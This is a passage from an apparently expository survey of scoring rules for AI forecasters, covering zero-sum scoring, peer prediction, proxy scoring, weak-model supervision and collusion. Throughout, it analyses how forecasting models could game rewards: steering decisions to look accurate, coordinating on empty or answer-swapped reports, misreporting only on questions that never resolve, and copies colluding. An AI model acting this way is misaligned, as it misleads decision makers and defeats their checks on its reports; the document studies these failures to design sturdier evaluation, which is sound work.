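Their other repair removes the advantage of predictable actions directly. It works when the same forecast applies to several independent outcomes, as when a company tries a treatment on many customers. If a share m of n outcomes are successes, the penalty is

(y − m)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

The second term is an unbiased estimate of how much of the first is due to chance. With two outcomes and a forecast of 0.7, the penalty is 0.09 after two successes, −0.21 after one and 0.49 after none. If the true probability is 0.7, the average penalty is zero. In general it is (y − p)², so the forecaster gains nothing from a more predictable event. The method also works for ordinary performative forecasts, and would make 0.70 optimal in the first example, but it can't help with a decision that happens only once.

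### Making two forecasters compete

In Hudson's solution, two or more forecasters give conditional forecasts for every action. The decision maker compares the most favorable forecast for each action and takes the action with the best one. Each forecaster then receives a difference score for that action, which is its own proper score minus the average of the others' scores. A more predictable action raises every forecaster's proper score equally, so no forecaster gains by steering the decision toward it. The method requires neither random choices nor a statement of what each outcome is worth.

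In the two-action example, two honest forecasters both expect a difference score of zero. There are three obvious ways to lie:

- If one forecaster understates the first action as 20%, the decision maker still takes it, because the other forecaster reports 50%. The liar expects to lose 0.09.
- If both understate it, the decision maker takes the second action and both score zero. But either could then report 50%, bring the first action back, and expect to gain 0.09.
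- If one overstates the second action as 60%, the decision maker takes that action, and the liar expects to lose 0.35² ≈ 0.12 to its honest rival.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, not just one, the decision maker takes the best action and every forecaster is honest about it. Forecasters have no positive reason to be honest about the other actions, but they can't be too inaccurate about them. If one forecaster's prediction for an action were inaccurate enough, a rival could make that action look better, get the decision maker to take it, and profit from the error. A decision maker who wants honest forecasts for more actions can choose randomly among the actions that seem acceptable, without risking a terrible one.

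Hudson also proves that, among schemes that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum scores can do this. The theorem doesn't cover paying in shares, because that treats outcomes differently according to their value. If the theorem applies, a developer is unlikely to get honest conditional forecasts by accident from an ordinary accuracy score.

Zero-sum scoring also fixes the example at the start of this section. Suppose two forecasters report on the event, the newspaper publishes their average, and each earns a difference score. The algebra then separates into one part for each forecaster, so each does best by reporting 0.70 whatever the other reports. A reply in the discussion of *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* adds that the forecasters can't gain by making the world less predictable either, since that hurts them all equally. The argument changes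 if a forecaster can also act on the world, because it might then bring about an outcome that its rival had called unlikely.

A large number of actions is manageable because the decision maker can split them into two halves, ask which half to keep, and repeat. About 10 comparisons are enough for 1,000 actions. Hudson shows that this process preserves the incentives.

### What happens when one forecaster knows more

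Hudson's proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. This example, adapted from Chen and colleagues, shows why that assumption matters. A manager must hire developer A or developer B and wants the one more likely to finish on time. Two forecasters believe that B has an 80% chance of doing so. One of them knows that A has a 70% chance, but its rival believes A's chance is 50% and reports that.

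If the informed forecaster is honest, the manager hires B and both forecasters score zero. If it reports 81% for A instead, the manager hires A, the worse developer. The forecaster's report is then off by 0.11 and its rival's by 0.20, so it expects to score 0.2² − 0.11² ≈ 0.028. Its knowledge about A can raise its score only if the manager hires A, so it has a reason to get A hired.

Hudson considers the assumption less worrying when both forecasters come from the same model, because they then have the same knowledge. This is plausible for two copies that read the same documents, but less so for two agents that search the web separately or for models from different companies.

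Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker usually chose actions whose forecast outcomes looked good. The training deliberately let the forecaster learn from its effect on the decision. With an ordinary accuracy score, the forecaster learned to steer the decision, becoming more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With a zero-sum score, both kinds of accuracy increased and the decision maker's results kept improving.

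In a second experiment, Hudson started with a forecaster that had already learned to steer events. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of the model removed this behavior faster and more completely than training that only took away the incentive to steer. The versions differed because the software randomly switched off parts of the network, which produced some disagreement between them. But neither had a large and lasting advantage in information, the case in which the proof fails.

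### Getting forecasters to mention what matters

An honest conditional forecast can still mislead if it groups the outcomes badly. In an example from Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, a company must decide whether to replace some software. It values the four possible results at 10, 9, 5 and 0:

| Result | Value | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
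| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The old software has the higher expected value, 7.60 against 7.45. But if the forecaster reports only a single probability of failure, and the company assumes that minor and major failures are equally likely, the new software seems better, at 7.83 against 7.10. The company would then make the wrong decision even though every probability in the forecast is correct.

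Hudson and colleagues prove that no score for a single forecaster can reliably elicit the simplest set of outcomes that contains everything relevant. Their solution again uses two forecasters. The first proposes a set of outcomes, and the second may split them more finely. Both score higher when their sets are simpler, but if the split changes the decision, the second receives a large reward and the first loses points. The first therefore does best by leaving out only details that wouldn't change the decision. The researchers combine this method with a version of Hudson's zero-sum score to elicit the probabilities as well.

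Their experiments tested the choice of information but not the probabilities. In one, a model learned to reveal just enough of a handwritten digit for another model to recognize it. After 400 training steps it revealed about 35 pixels on average, and the other model was right more than 98.5% of the time.

In another experiment, Claude Opus 5 proposed tests to help a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, decide which of two programs was better. When the researchers simply asked for tests, Claude Opus 5 gave nearly 14 on average. Firm requests for brevity cut this to just under two, but the weaker model then made worse decisions. Telling Claude Opus 5 to act as if it were being scored under the two-forecaster scheme led to better decisions with fewer tests than the ordinary prompts did. So a capable model can respond usefully to a description of the incentives without being trained on them.

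Training on the scheme taught six of eight open models to propose fewer tests, and accuracy stayed roughly level for all but one. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, instead proposed many more tests, apparently because the task was too hard for it to learn what the scheme rewarded.

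## Scoring forecasts against other forecasts when no outcome is available

The schemes described so far depend on someone learning what happened. A forecast of sea levels in 2100 will resolve too late for its score to help anyone train or choose a model, and a forecast of what a rejected policy would have done will never resolve. Other questions have answers that outsiders can't check, such as whether a government came close to ordering an attack. Waiting is a problem even for ordinary questions. Paleka and colleagues note that the most trustworthy test of a language model is to have it forecast open questions and wait for the outcomes, but this is too slow for developers who want a quick comparison.

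Peer prediction scores a forecaster's report by how well it predicts another participant's report, so it needs no outcome. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004; journal version 2005) designed it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* for product reviews and the refereeing of papers. They also describe a case where the outcome is visible but useless for scoring, because an admissions committee member who can veto a candidate can always make her own low rating come true.

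### Turning a report into a forecast of another report

Paying people for agreeing with each other does not reward honesty when one answer is much more common than the other. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A buyer has a good experience 85% of the time if the product is good and 45% of the time if it is bad. A buyer who has a bad experience still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good one. If her pay depends on matching the next buyer, she will say her experience was good.

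Miller and colleagues avoid this by using each report to make a forecast. Suppose two AI forecasters investigate whether a rejected policy would have had a high or a low effect on employment. Both answers are equally likely at the start, each forecaster's research points to the right one 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The scheme has three steps:

1. Each forecaster reports "high" or "low".
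2. The designer works out how likely the other forecaster is to report "high", given this report. After a report of "high", the probability is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After "low", it is 0.32.
3. The designer scores that probability against the other forecaster's actual report, using a proper scoring rule.

If a forecaster's research points to "high" and the other forecaster is honest, it expects a Brier reward of 0.782 for saying "high" and 0.653 for saying "low". The difference is 0.36², the square of the gap between the two forecasts. In the product example, the buyer with a bad experience expects 0.751 for reporting it and 0.720 for hiding it. The next buyer will probably report a good experience, but the designer's forecast already accounts for this, so the first buyer has no reason to adjust her own report.

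The same payments can also reward effort. A forecaster that skips the research and always says "high" expects a payment of 0.718 if the other forecaster is honest, which is 0.065 less than it would expect from doing the research and reporting honestly. If the research costs more than 0.065, the designer can scale up all the payments to make it worthwhile.

A forecast is usually a probability rather than a one-word answer. Miller and colleagues show that the method can also elicit rough probabilities when there are only two possible truths, as on a yes-or-no question. The designer divides the probability scale into equal intervals, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and a forecaster does best by naming the interval that contains its belief, as long as the others name theirs honestly too.

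All of this requires the designer to know the starting probabilities and the accuracy of the research, and the forecasters to agree with the designer about both. Suppose one forecaster was 90% sure from the start that the policy would have had a high effect. If its research then points to "low", it is still 69% sure of "high", and it puts the probability that the other forecaster will say "high" at 0.62. The designer, who assumes even starting odds, would convert an honest report of "low" into a probability of 0.32 that the other forecaster says "high", and a report of "high" into 0.68. Since 0.68 is much closer to 0.62, the forecaster can expect a better score if it lies. Miller and colleagues suggest also asking participants for their starting beliefs, ideally before they see any evidence.

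A similar problem arises when a participant knows more about the other participants than the designer does. Miller and colleagues describe an economist on a review panel who has some idea of how the computer scientists will judge a proposal. She can predict their reports better than the designer can, so she may misstate her own view to move the designer's forecast of those reports closer to hers. An AI forecaster that recognizes which model it is paired with could do the same.

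### An empty equilibrium that pays more than honesty

This scheme has other equilibria besides honest reporting. Suppose both forecasters always say "high", whatever their research shows. The designer converts each report into a forecast of 0.68 that the other report will be "high". It always is, so each forecaster scores 1 − 0.32² = 0.898. A forecaster that switched to "low" would score only 0.538, so neither has a reason to deviate. Both score more than the 0.782 they would get for honesty, and they can skip the research.

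Other schemes of this kind have the same problem. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) reports that earlier work had shown that always reporting "good" and always reporting "bad" are both equilibria in such schemes, and that participants earn more in at least one of them than by being honest. A designer can choose payments that make honesty the only equilibrium, but only with exact knowledge of all the probabilities and only if participants don't randomize their answers.

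People might not reach the higher-reward equilibrium, since each would have to trust the others to use it, but training could reach it more easily. If a developer trained several copies of a model on this reward and scored each copy against the others, any drift toward "high" would raise the reward for drifting further.

### Rewarding answers that are more common than predicted

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes the reward for empty agreement. Each participant gives an answer and also predicts what share of the participants will give each answer. The answer then earns

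ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

where the average is geometric. An answer that is more common than people predicted earns a positive score. Participants also receive a second score for the accuracy of their predictions.

Suppose many forecasters investigate the rejected policy and the true answer is "high". If they are honest, 80% of them will say "high". Those who say "high" will predict that 68% of the others do too, while those who say "low" will predict that 32% of the others say "high". The geometric mean of these predictions is about 58.5%, so "high" scores ln(0.80 ÷ 0.585) = 0.313, while "low" scores −0.621. If the true answer is "low", the two scores swap. A forecaster who concludes "high" is 80% sure that the truth is "high", so it expects to score 0.126 for saying "high" and −0.434 for saying "low".

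The method works because a forecaster treats its own finding as evidence of what others will find. A forecaster whose research points to "high" expects a larger share of "high" answers than one whose research points to "low". It therefore expects the actual share of "high" answers to exceed the average prediction of that share.

If everyone always says "high" and predicts that everyone else will, the actual and predicted shares are both 100%, and the score is ln 1 = 0. Honesty now earns a higher score, as long as the second score has a weight below 1 in this example, because an honest forecaster's predictions are imperfect and lose it 0.126 on average.

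The serum can also reward a minority answer. Suppose everyone knows that 85% of forecasters would say yes if an event were going to happen, and that 55% would say yes if it weren't. Each forecaster will then predict that between 55% and 85% will say yes. If only 55% do, "no" is more common than predicted, and those who gave it earn a positive score.

But the method relies on strong assumptions about the participants. *Collective Revelation* lists the usual ones, which are that independent random events determine people's beliefs and that all the participants know the distribution of those events, although the designer doesn't need to. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that the guarantee also requires a very large number of participants. They add that a later version for small groups has the original problem again, because participants earn the highest possible reward if they all give the same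 answer.

### Rewarding agreement beyond chance

A designer with several similar questions can measure how often two forecasters would agree by habit alone and subtract that from their scores. In the simplest version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, forecasters A and B both answer question 1. A also answers question 2, and B also answers question 3. A earns a point if the two answers to question 1 match, and loses a point if its answer to question 2 matches B's answer to question 3. Because questions 2 and 3 are different, a match between those answers is not evidence that either is correct.

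If both forecasters always say "high", each gains a point and loses a point, and so scores zero. In the running example, honest forecasters match 68% of the time on the shared question and 50% of the time on different ones, so each has an expected score of 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. A forecaster that always lies while the other is honest has an expected score of −0.18. One that does no research has an expected score of zero, whatever it reports.

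Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that doing the research and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives forecasters a higher reward. The result holds even if forecasters differ in ability and use different strategies on different questions. The designer doesn't have to know the starting probabilities or how accurate anyone is, only that each forecaster is right at least half the time. But each question must have only two possible answers, and the questions must be independent and drawn from the same population. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes the assumption of independent, similar questions as standard for such schemes. The assumption suits labeling photographs better than forecasting the same few months of politics.

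The reward is also close to zero for rare events. If the true answer is "high" on only 1% of questions, two forecasters who are each right 80% of the time still match on 68% of shared questions, but their answers to different questions now match 67.3% of the time. Honest work earns the difference, 0.007, which is about a twenty-fifth as much as before. A designer who wanted careful forecasts of unlikely catastrophes would have to increase the payments to compensate.

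Shnayder and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended the idea to more than two answers. Their correlated agreement mechanism gives credit for any pair of answers that occurs together more often than chance, whether or not the two are identical. They prove that no equilibrium scores higher than honesty and that answering without looking scores strictly lower, but some dishonest reports may score the same as honest ones. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), the mechanism strictly rewards honesty if no two answers have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations with the other forecaster's answers.

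Probability forecasts of a single kind of event badly violate this condition. Suppose that half of such events happen and that forecasters' errors are independent. If one forecaster reports more than 50%, the event is more likely than usual, and so is every report above 50% from the other forecaster. Reports of 60% and 90% therefore have the same pattern of correlations. A forecaster that believes 90% scores just as well by reporting 60%, so the mechanism only rewards it for reporting on the correct side of 50%.

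These schemes differ in what they assume:

| Scheme | What the designer must know | What it requires of forecasters and questions |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | Starting probabilities and signal accuracy | Forecasters share the designer's starting beliefs |
| Bayesian truth serum | Neither | Very many forecasters with shared starting beliefs |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | That each forecaster is right at least half the time | Several similar, independent questions with two answers |
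| Correlated agreement | Which answers occur together, or enough data to estimate it | Several similar, independent questions |

Under all four methods, two forecasters can earn the same reward for a shared mistake as for a shared insight, which matters a lot when the forecasters are similar language models.

### Scoring against a sharpened average of other models

The schemes above mostly elicit answers from a short list. Proxy scoring works directly with probabilities. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, replace the outcome in an ordinary scoring rule with a stand-in that is available at once, such as a combination of other people's forecasts. With a proxy z, the Brier reward becomes

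1 − (y − z)²

If the forecaster expects the proxy to average m, its expected reward is 1 − (y − m)² minus the variance of the proxy. Its best report is therefore m, so it will be honest only if m equals its own belief p. The proxy itself can still differ from p. For example, a forecaster that believes the probability is 0.7 might think the proxy has a two-thirds chance of being 0.9 and a one-third chance of being 0.3. Those average 0.7, so its best strategy is to report 0.7, its honest belief.

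Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues found, using data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, that proxy scores were competitive with ordinary scores when there were few questions. This is plausible because single outcomes are noisy, which is also why WOMAC, the contest design that scores forecasts against those of the best forecasters, predicted skill well.

*Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* (Hege and Kutyniok, 2026) applies the method to language models, scoring each model against a sharpened average of the other models' forecasts. The calculation converts each probability to log odds, takes the average, moves it further from even odds, and converts it back to a probability. If the other models' forecasts are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the average is about 0.71 before sharpening. Doubling the log odds, an arbitrary choice of sharpening, raises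 it to 0.85.

Sharpening the average makes sense if each model has seen only part of the evidence. Three models that independently lean the same way provide more evidence together than any one alone, so a plain average stays too close to 0.5. Scoring against the plain average would also give a confident model a reason to moderate its forecast. Hege and Kutyniok found that simple means and medians could perform poorly as proxies for the outcome, while the sharpened average did consistently well.

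The proxy scores correlated strongly with scores based on real outcomes, including the Brier score. They predicted models' future performance almost as well as Brier scores did and varied much less over time. This is good evidence that proxy scores can pick out the better models. But the correlation was measured on forecasts the models had already made. Training a model on proxy scores would reward it for predicting the other models' forecasts, which could weaken the correlation.

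As with WOMAC, the clearest danger is that the proxy penalizes a forecaster for being right when the others are wrong. Suppose a model has found a document that the others missed and correctly believes an event has a probability of 0.9, while the sharpened average is 0.2. Its proxy reward is 0.51 if it reports 0.9 and 1 if it reports 0.2, so honest reporting lowers its reward by 0.49. If it were scored on real outcomes, its expected reward would be 0.91 for reporting 0.9 and 0.42 for reporting 0.2, so honest reporting would raise its expected reward by the same amount.

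The model might still report honestly if it didn't know what the others thought, but its score would still suffer. Proxy scoring is therefore most useful for ranking models that know less than the group and least useful for recognizing a model that knows more. An evaluator could use proxy scores for a quick first comparison and revise the ranking as questions resolve, although such revision isn't possible for questions that never resolve.

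### Using a weak model to score stronger ones

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, built a version of peer prediction for written answers. It has three roles. The source is the model whose answer is up for scoring. The target is another model that answers the same question. The expert is a third model, possibly much weaker, that estimates how likely the target was to write the answer it did. The expert makes this estimate twice, once with the source's answer in view and once without it. The source's score is

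log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

A source scores highly if its answer makes the target's answer easier to predict. Participants take turns as source and target, and each participant's total score covers every pairing and every expert. Experts can also earn rewards based on the log score of their estimates.

In the running example, the expert puts the chance that the target will report "high" at 50% before seeing the source's answer and at 68% after seeing the source report "high". A source that reports "high" scores ln(0.68 ÷ 0.5) = 0.307 if the target also reports "high" and −0.446 if it doesn't. If the target is honest, the source's expected score is 0.066 for reporting honestly and −0.205 for lying.

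Unlike proxy scoring, this method doesn't require the source's answer to resemble the target's. Qiu and colleagues argue that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so a correct answer can help the expert predict a mistaken one. In principle, a model that is alone in being right could therefore still score well, but only if the expert can infer the likely mistake from the correct answer, which would be difficult for a very small model.

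### Training and evaluation results

To test the score as a training signal, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to undo the damage without using any correct answers. Their data came from 37,079 questions in 85 subjects. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, served as participants, and the only expert was a model with 135 million weights. They trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers to prefer the high-scoring ones.

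This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on a language model's 1-to-10 grades of the answers, even when the grading model had 7 billion parameters.

The result shows that the expert's scores generally favored truthful answers from these participants, which is impressive for an expert about one sixtieth of their size. Qiu and colleagues also see it as a sign that the method withstands optimization pressure. That slightly overstates the result, because they scored the pairs before the training began, so the model could not try new answers and learn which ones misled the expert.

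A second set of experiments compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model, which differed only in their prompts. Direct grading was worse than guessing at distinguishing them when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the grader. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and generally worked better as the gap grew. The researchers think this is because a strong expert can work out most of the answer itself, while a weak one has to rely on the source, so a false answer hurts the weak expert's prediction more. They saw a similar trend with a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback.

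The advantage doesn't extend to large experts. In another test, Qiu and colleagues measured how well each method's scores correlated with whether answers were correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion weights:

| Size of expert or grader | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

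All the correlations are low, partly because an answer is either right or wrong while the scores vary continuously. Direct grading by the largest model gave the best result, and peer prediction with that model as the expert gave misleading scores. A developer with a capable and trustworthy grader should therefore probably use it. Peer prediction is for cases where no such grader exists, and even then the developer needs some questions with known answers to find out which expert works.

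The method's performance also varied by subject. When the researchers averaged scores and accuracy within each subject area, the two had a correlation of 0.80 for mathematics and 0.82 for biology, but 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. None of these experiments used forecasts, but questions about politics or the effects of a policy seem closer to the subjects where the method did badly than to mathematics.

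### What the theorems about shared beliefs guarantee

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem, adapted from work by Schoenebeck and Yu, shows that it is an equilibrium for all participants and experts to be honest, and that no other equilibrium gives them a higher reward. It assumes that they all start with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related.

The theorem also assumes that the experts adapt to whatever the participants do. If all the participants always say "high" and the expert's predictions already account for this, seeing the source's answer doesn't improve them, and the score is zero. If the expert instead predicted as though the participants were honest, each would score 0.307, more than four times the 0.066 they could get by being honest. In the experiments, the expert saw three earlier questions with both participants' answers before each prediction, so it had some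 chance to adapt to such a pattern.

The second theorem drops the assumption of shared beliefs. It requires only that participants and experts draw their starting beliefs from the same population, that these beliefs don't differ too much, and that there are enough of both. Then, with high probability, nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating from honesty alone. The number of participants and the number of experts must each be at least

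(16(I + L)/ε) × log((I + L)/ε + |A|/δ)

Here, I is the limit on how strongly one participant's answer can bear on another's, L is the limit on how far starting beliefs can differ, |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure.

The required number of participants and experts is large even for simple questions. In the running example, an honest participant earns only 0.066, so ε must be well below that to be meaningful. With I from that example, ε = 0.01, starting probabilities that differ by a factor of at most 1.5, and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires about 6,600 participants and 6,600 experts. The true requirement may be larger, because a term in the published proof grows with 1/ε². For free-text answers of about 1,000 characters, the requirement rises into the millions because there are so many possible answers. The main experiments used four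 participants and one expert, so the theorem doesn't explain their success, which is separate evidence.

### If every forecaster swaps the answers

None of these schemes observes the truth, so forecasters could agree on a code. Suppose they all do their research carefully and then say "low" when they find "high" and "high" when they find "low". The expected rewards in the running example are:

| Scheme | All honest | One lies | All say "high" | All swap |
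|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues (Brier reward) | 0.782 | 0.653 | 0.898 | 0.782 |
| Bayesian truth serum (answer score) | 0.126 | −0.434 | 0 | 0.126 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 0.18 | −0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Qiu and colleagues (adapting expert) | 0.066 | −0.205 | 0 | 0.066 |

Swapping scores exactly the same as honesty in every row. Qiu and colleagues' proof shows why this happens in their scheme, where the expected score is the mutual information between two participants' answers, meaning how much one reveals about the other. Merging or discarding answers lowers this information, but renaming them one for one leaves it unchanged. Their theorem rules out equilibria that score higher than honesty, but not ones that score the same.

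*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that a scheme that doesn't use the participants' starting probabilities can't always reward honesty more than every other equilibrium. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) argues that the remaining guarantee is strong, since relabelling is unnatural and risky and takes as much effort as telling the truth. That seems right for strangers who can't talk to each other, but it is less reassuring for copies of one model, which could all learn the same relabelling in training.

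A designer who knows the starting probabilities can break the tie between honest and swapped answers if those probabilities are uneven. In Miller and colleagues' product example, buyers have good experiences 65% of the time. If they all swapped their answers, their average score would be 0.718 instead of 0.780. A buyer with a bad experience would then score higher by reporting it truthfully, so swapping isn't an equilibrium.

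Another remedy is to include some reports from people the designer trusts. Dasgupta and Ghosh state that honesty becomes "essentially the only equilibrium" of their scheme if there is any chance, however small, that a trusted participant answers each question. A small chance does eliminate the equilibrium in which everyone says "high", because doing the research then has an expected score slightly above zero, but swapping is harder to eliminate. If a forecaster has a 10% chance of facing a trusted participant and a 90% chance of facing one that swaps, its expected score is 0.144 for swapping and −0.144 for honesty. In this example, honesty has the higher expected score only if the chance of facing a trusted participant is above 50%.

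With language models, the expert's knowledge of ordinary language might help, since it has learned from text in which "high" means high. Qiu and colleagues didn't test a shared code, but they did vary how many of four participants were deceptive. With an expert of 7 billion weights, deceptive answers outscored honest ones when two or more participants were deceptive. With an expert of 360 million weights, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

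The most direct check is to include some questions that will resolve. On ten such questions, honest forecasters in the running example would average eight right answers and those that swapped would average two. But forecasters that could tell which questions can never resolve, such as those about rejected policies, could pass this check by swapping only on those.

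## Collusion among forecasters and agreement among similar models

Forecasters can coordinate to game a scoring scheme that never observes outcomes, for example by all swapping their answers. They can also gain from coordinating under a proper score based on real outcomes.

### How two forecasters gain by hiding a disagreement

Suppose one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.4, another believes 0.8, and each earns the Brier reward. Their combined rewards are:

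| Reports | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.8 | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.68 | 1.28 |

Two forecasters whose probabilities for an event are 0.4 and 0.8 can lower their total squared error by 0.08, whatever the outcome, if they both report 0.6. A group's total squared error is the error its members would have if they all reported their average, plus the sum of their squared distances from that average. Reporting the same number eliminates the second part, which here is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

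Each forecaster expects to lose 0.04 by reporting 0.6 on its own, so they have to share the gain. The first pays the second 0.16 if the event happens, and the second pays the first 0.24 if it doesn't. Either way, each ends up 0.04 better off than if both had reported honestly.

Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, call this arbitrage. They prove that every strictly proper rule for yes-or-no questions allows it whenever the forecasters disagree. The proof uses the curve G, an honest forecaster's expected reward. If the forecasters believe 0.4 and 0.8, the average of the tangents to G at those two points is a line below the curve, so it can move up until it touches. If both forecasters report the probability where it touches, their average score rises by the distance the line moved, whatever the outcome. Under the log score, that probability is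 about 0.62. Neyman extended the result to any number of outcomes and showed that this common report gives the largest guaranteed gain.

The forecasters don't need to know about the scheme. A website could collect the forecasts of 0.4 and 0.8, pay both people what they would have earned by reporting directly, submit 0.6 twice, and keep the extra 0.08. Chun and Shachter point out that a middleman like this profits without knowing anything about the event.

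The person paying for the forecasts can no longer see that the forecasters disagreed, give more weight to the one she trusts, or learn which is more accurate. She can't be sure that 0.6 is their average belief either, because any common report from about 0.56 to 0.63 guarantees the pair a profit. But identical reports don't prove collusion. The Good Judgment Project had forecasters deliberate in small groups (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020, *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*). Two forecasters who both came to believe 0.6 after discussing the evidence would be honest if they both reported 0.6.

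### Why difference scores protect only against the whole group

With two forecasters, difference scores always add up to zero, as do scores under Hudson's zero-sum rule, so the pair has nothing to gain. With a third forecaster, the pair's combined difference score is the average of their Brier rewards minus the third forecaster's reward. If both report 0.6, together they gain 0.04 whatever happens, and the third forecaster loses 0.04. Chun and Shachter proved the same weakness for a version that subtracts the average of everyone's scores, including the forecaster's own, in which case the pair gains about 0.027.

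Under Metaculus's peer score, a coalition of m forecasters out of n keeps a share (n − m)/(n − 1) of the gain it would make under ordinary scores. A pair among 173 bots would keep more than 99% of it, so the peer score offers almost no protection against small coalitions in a large tournament.

Choosing each forecaster's rival at random doesn't reduce colluders' average gain. With four forecasters in random pairs, two colluders face each other a third of the time and gain nothing. Otherwise they both face outsiders and gain 0.08. Their average gain is 0.053, the same as they would get from difference scores against everyone. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (Edwards, 2024) proposed random pairs as a complete solution, but its proof covered only the case where colluders are paired with each other. Edwards later withdrew the paper.

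### Contracts that remove the guaranteed gain

Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any strictly proper scheme could prevent arbitrage. Freeman and colleagues found one that works if every report stays between some small number ε and 1 − ε. Let T be the sum of all n reports minus n/2. A forecaster that reports y receives

T^k + k(x − y)T^(k − 1)

where k is an even number larger than (n + 2)/(2ε). This is the usual tangent construction, except that the forecasters all share one curve and their combined reports determine the point on it. A coalition's total payment depends only on the sum of its reports. Raising that sum increases the payment if the event happens and reduces it if it doesn't, so no change is certain to pay.

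The payments vary enormously. With five forecasters and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, k must be at least 36. If all five report just under 0.9 and the event doesn't happen, each owes about a trillion dollars. If four report 0.5 and the fifth believes 0.7, the fifth expects to gain less than 10^(−25) dollars by reporting 0.7 instead of 0.5. Scaling down the payments would reduce the losses but make this gain even smaller.

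Freeman and colleagues also suggest paying everyone the score of the median report. A coalition can't guarantee itself a profit by moving the median, and a forecaster acting alone can't gain by lying. But a forecaster has a reason to be honest only when its report might affect the median, which is rare in a large field. Good and bad forecasters also earn the same amount. Adding a point for being on the correct side of 0.5 roughly separates good forecasters from bad ones and still prevents arbitrage, provided the median payment is small enough.

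Neyman and Roughgarden removed the limits on reports in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021). With n forecasters, each receives its own Brier reward minus (n − 1)² times the Brier reward of the others' average report, apart from a term for an exception involving reports of 0 or 1.

A short calculation shows why this works. Let e be a forecaster's error, y − x, and let E be the sum of everyone's errors. The others' average error is (E − e)/(n − 1), and the factor (n − 1)² cancels the denominator when we square it. Apart from a constant, the payment is

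(E − e)² − e² = E(E − 2e)

A coalition's total payment depends on its members' individual errors only through their sum. Two forecasters therefore receive the same total for reporting 0.4 and 0.8 as for both reporting 0.6. If they change their average report, they gain under one outcome and lose under the other.

The drawback is that each forecaster's payment depends far more on the other forecasters' accuracy than on its own report. With 173 forecasters, the multiplier is 29,584, so a change of 0.01 in the Brier reward of the others' average forecast changes a forecaster's payment by about 296, while its own report can change the payment by at most 1.

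Neyman and Roughgarden also note that a coalition can still raise its expected payment by taking a risk. Suppose three forecasters all believe 0.5 and agree to report 1. The table compares this with the original pair, whose third rival is honest:

| Payment | Pair believing 0.4 and 0.8 both report 0.6 | Three believing 0.5 all report 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier reward | Pair gains 0.08 for certain | Each expects to lose 0.25 |
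| Difference score | Pair gains 0.04 for certain | No change |
| Neyman and Roughgarden | No change | Each expects to gain 0.75 |

The contract penalizes each forecaster so heavily for the others' accuracy that all three benefit from being inaccurate together. Any one of them could still do better by returning to 0.5, so the collusion fails unless something enforces it.

### What changes when the forecasters are copies

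Human colluders have to find each other, agree on what to report, share the gain and trust each other to keep the agreement. An operator that enters several AI forecasters needs none of this, because it chooses every report and collects all the rewards. Copies of a model that a developer trains on their combined reward don't need to agree either, since training will favor whatever raises that reward.

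Copies of one model might coordinate even when each pursues only its own reward. When honest reporting is an equilibrium, no copy can gain by misreporting alone, but several might gain by misreporting together. Copies given the same question tend to reason alike, so one that finds an argument for misreporting can expect the others to find it too. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) similarly argue that sellers who all use one model to set prices could arrive at collusive prices without communicating, because of their shared preferences.

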